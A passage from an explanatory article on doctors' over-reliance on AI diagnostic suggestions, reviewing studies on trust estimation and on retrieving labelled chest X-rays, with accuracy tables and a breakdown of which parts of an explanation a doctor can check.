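It is less clear that people were checking the explanations. In the main experiments, GPT-4o had written arguments for and against every option, right or wrong, so a good argument for an option didn't show that it was right. People also had to wait 15 seconds before answering when they saw supporting reasons. In a separate experiment, a ten-second pause without an explanation reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so some of the benefit may come from having time to think.

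There are practical obstacles too. The doctor rarely learns the right diagnosis immediately, and measuring how much she trusts a chatbot would mean asking her repeatedly. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's earlier results with the AI, but the estimates were poor at identifying when trust was high or low. They also warn that developers could use such estimates to manipulate people.

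### A second look at X-rays

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) gave doctors examples they could use to check an AI's suggestions. In the study, 69 doctors, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, choosing from 14 options. The AI was right about two-thirds of the X-rays. Some of its suggestions came with four other X-rays for which physicians had confirmed the suggested diagnosis.

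| Shown with the X-ray | Doctors' accuracy when the AI was right | Doctors' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 24% |
| The AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four labelled X-rays | 69% | 27% |

The labelled X-rays may have helped doctors accept correct diagnoses, but the five-point difference is well within the margin of error. There is no sign that they helped doctors reject wrong ones. Overall accuracy was about 55 per cent with labelled X-rays, compared with 52 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone. The paper gives the overall figure for labelled X-rays as 70 per cent, but that covers only cases where the AI was right.

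The choice of images probably limited the benefit. The program showed only images of the diagnosis the AI had made. A doctor could see whether her patient's X-ray looked like a typical case of that diagnosis, but not whether it looked more like something else.

### What a user can check

Examples and texts leave the user with different work to do. In the heart disease case, the doctor could make these checks:

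| Explanation | Question | What she needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Past patient | Is he like the new patient? | Both records and a sense of which differences matter |
| Past patient | Is his recorded diagnosis right? | A reliable record of what happened to him |
| Text | Are its statements about the patient true? | The new patient's record |
| Text | Are its general medical claims true? | Medical knowledge or a source |
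| Text | Do its statements agree with each other? | Only the text |
| Text | Does the conclusion follow? | Medical knowledge, including what the text leaves out |

The easiest checks aren't always the most informative. A doctor can easily check whether a past patient resembles the new one or whether a written explanation is consistent, but the two patients may still have different illnesses, and the explanation may still be wrong. The model's record on similar cases, a link to a source or a heat map can help by giving the doctor something else to check.

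The hardest thing to check in a written explanation is whether the conclusion follows from the reasons, and an example could help with that. Suppose the system shows the doctor a man of similar age whose ECG, exercise test and blood pressure were also normal, but who did have heart disease. She would see that the reasons in the paragraph don't rule out the illness. She couldn't judge from one patient how common such exceptions are, so she would also need to know how many similar men turned out to be healthy. None of these experiments paired a written explanation with such a counterexample.
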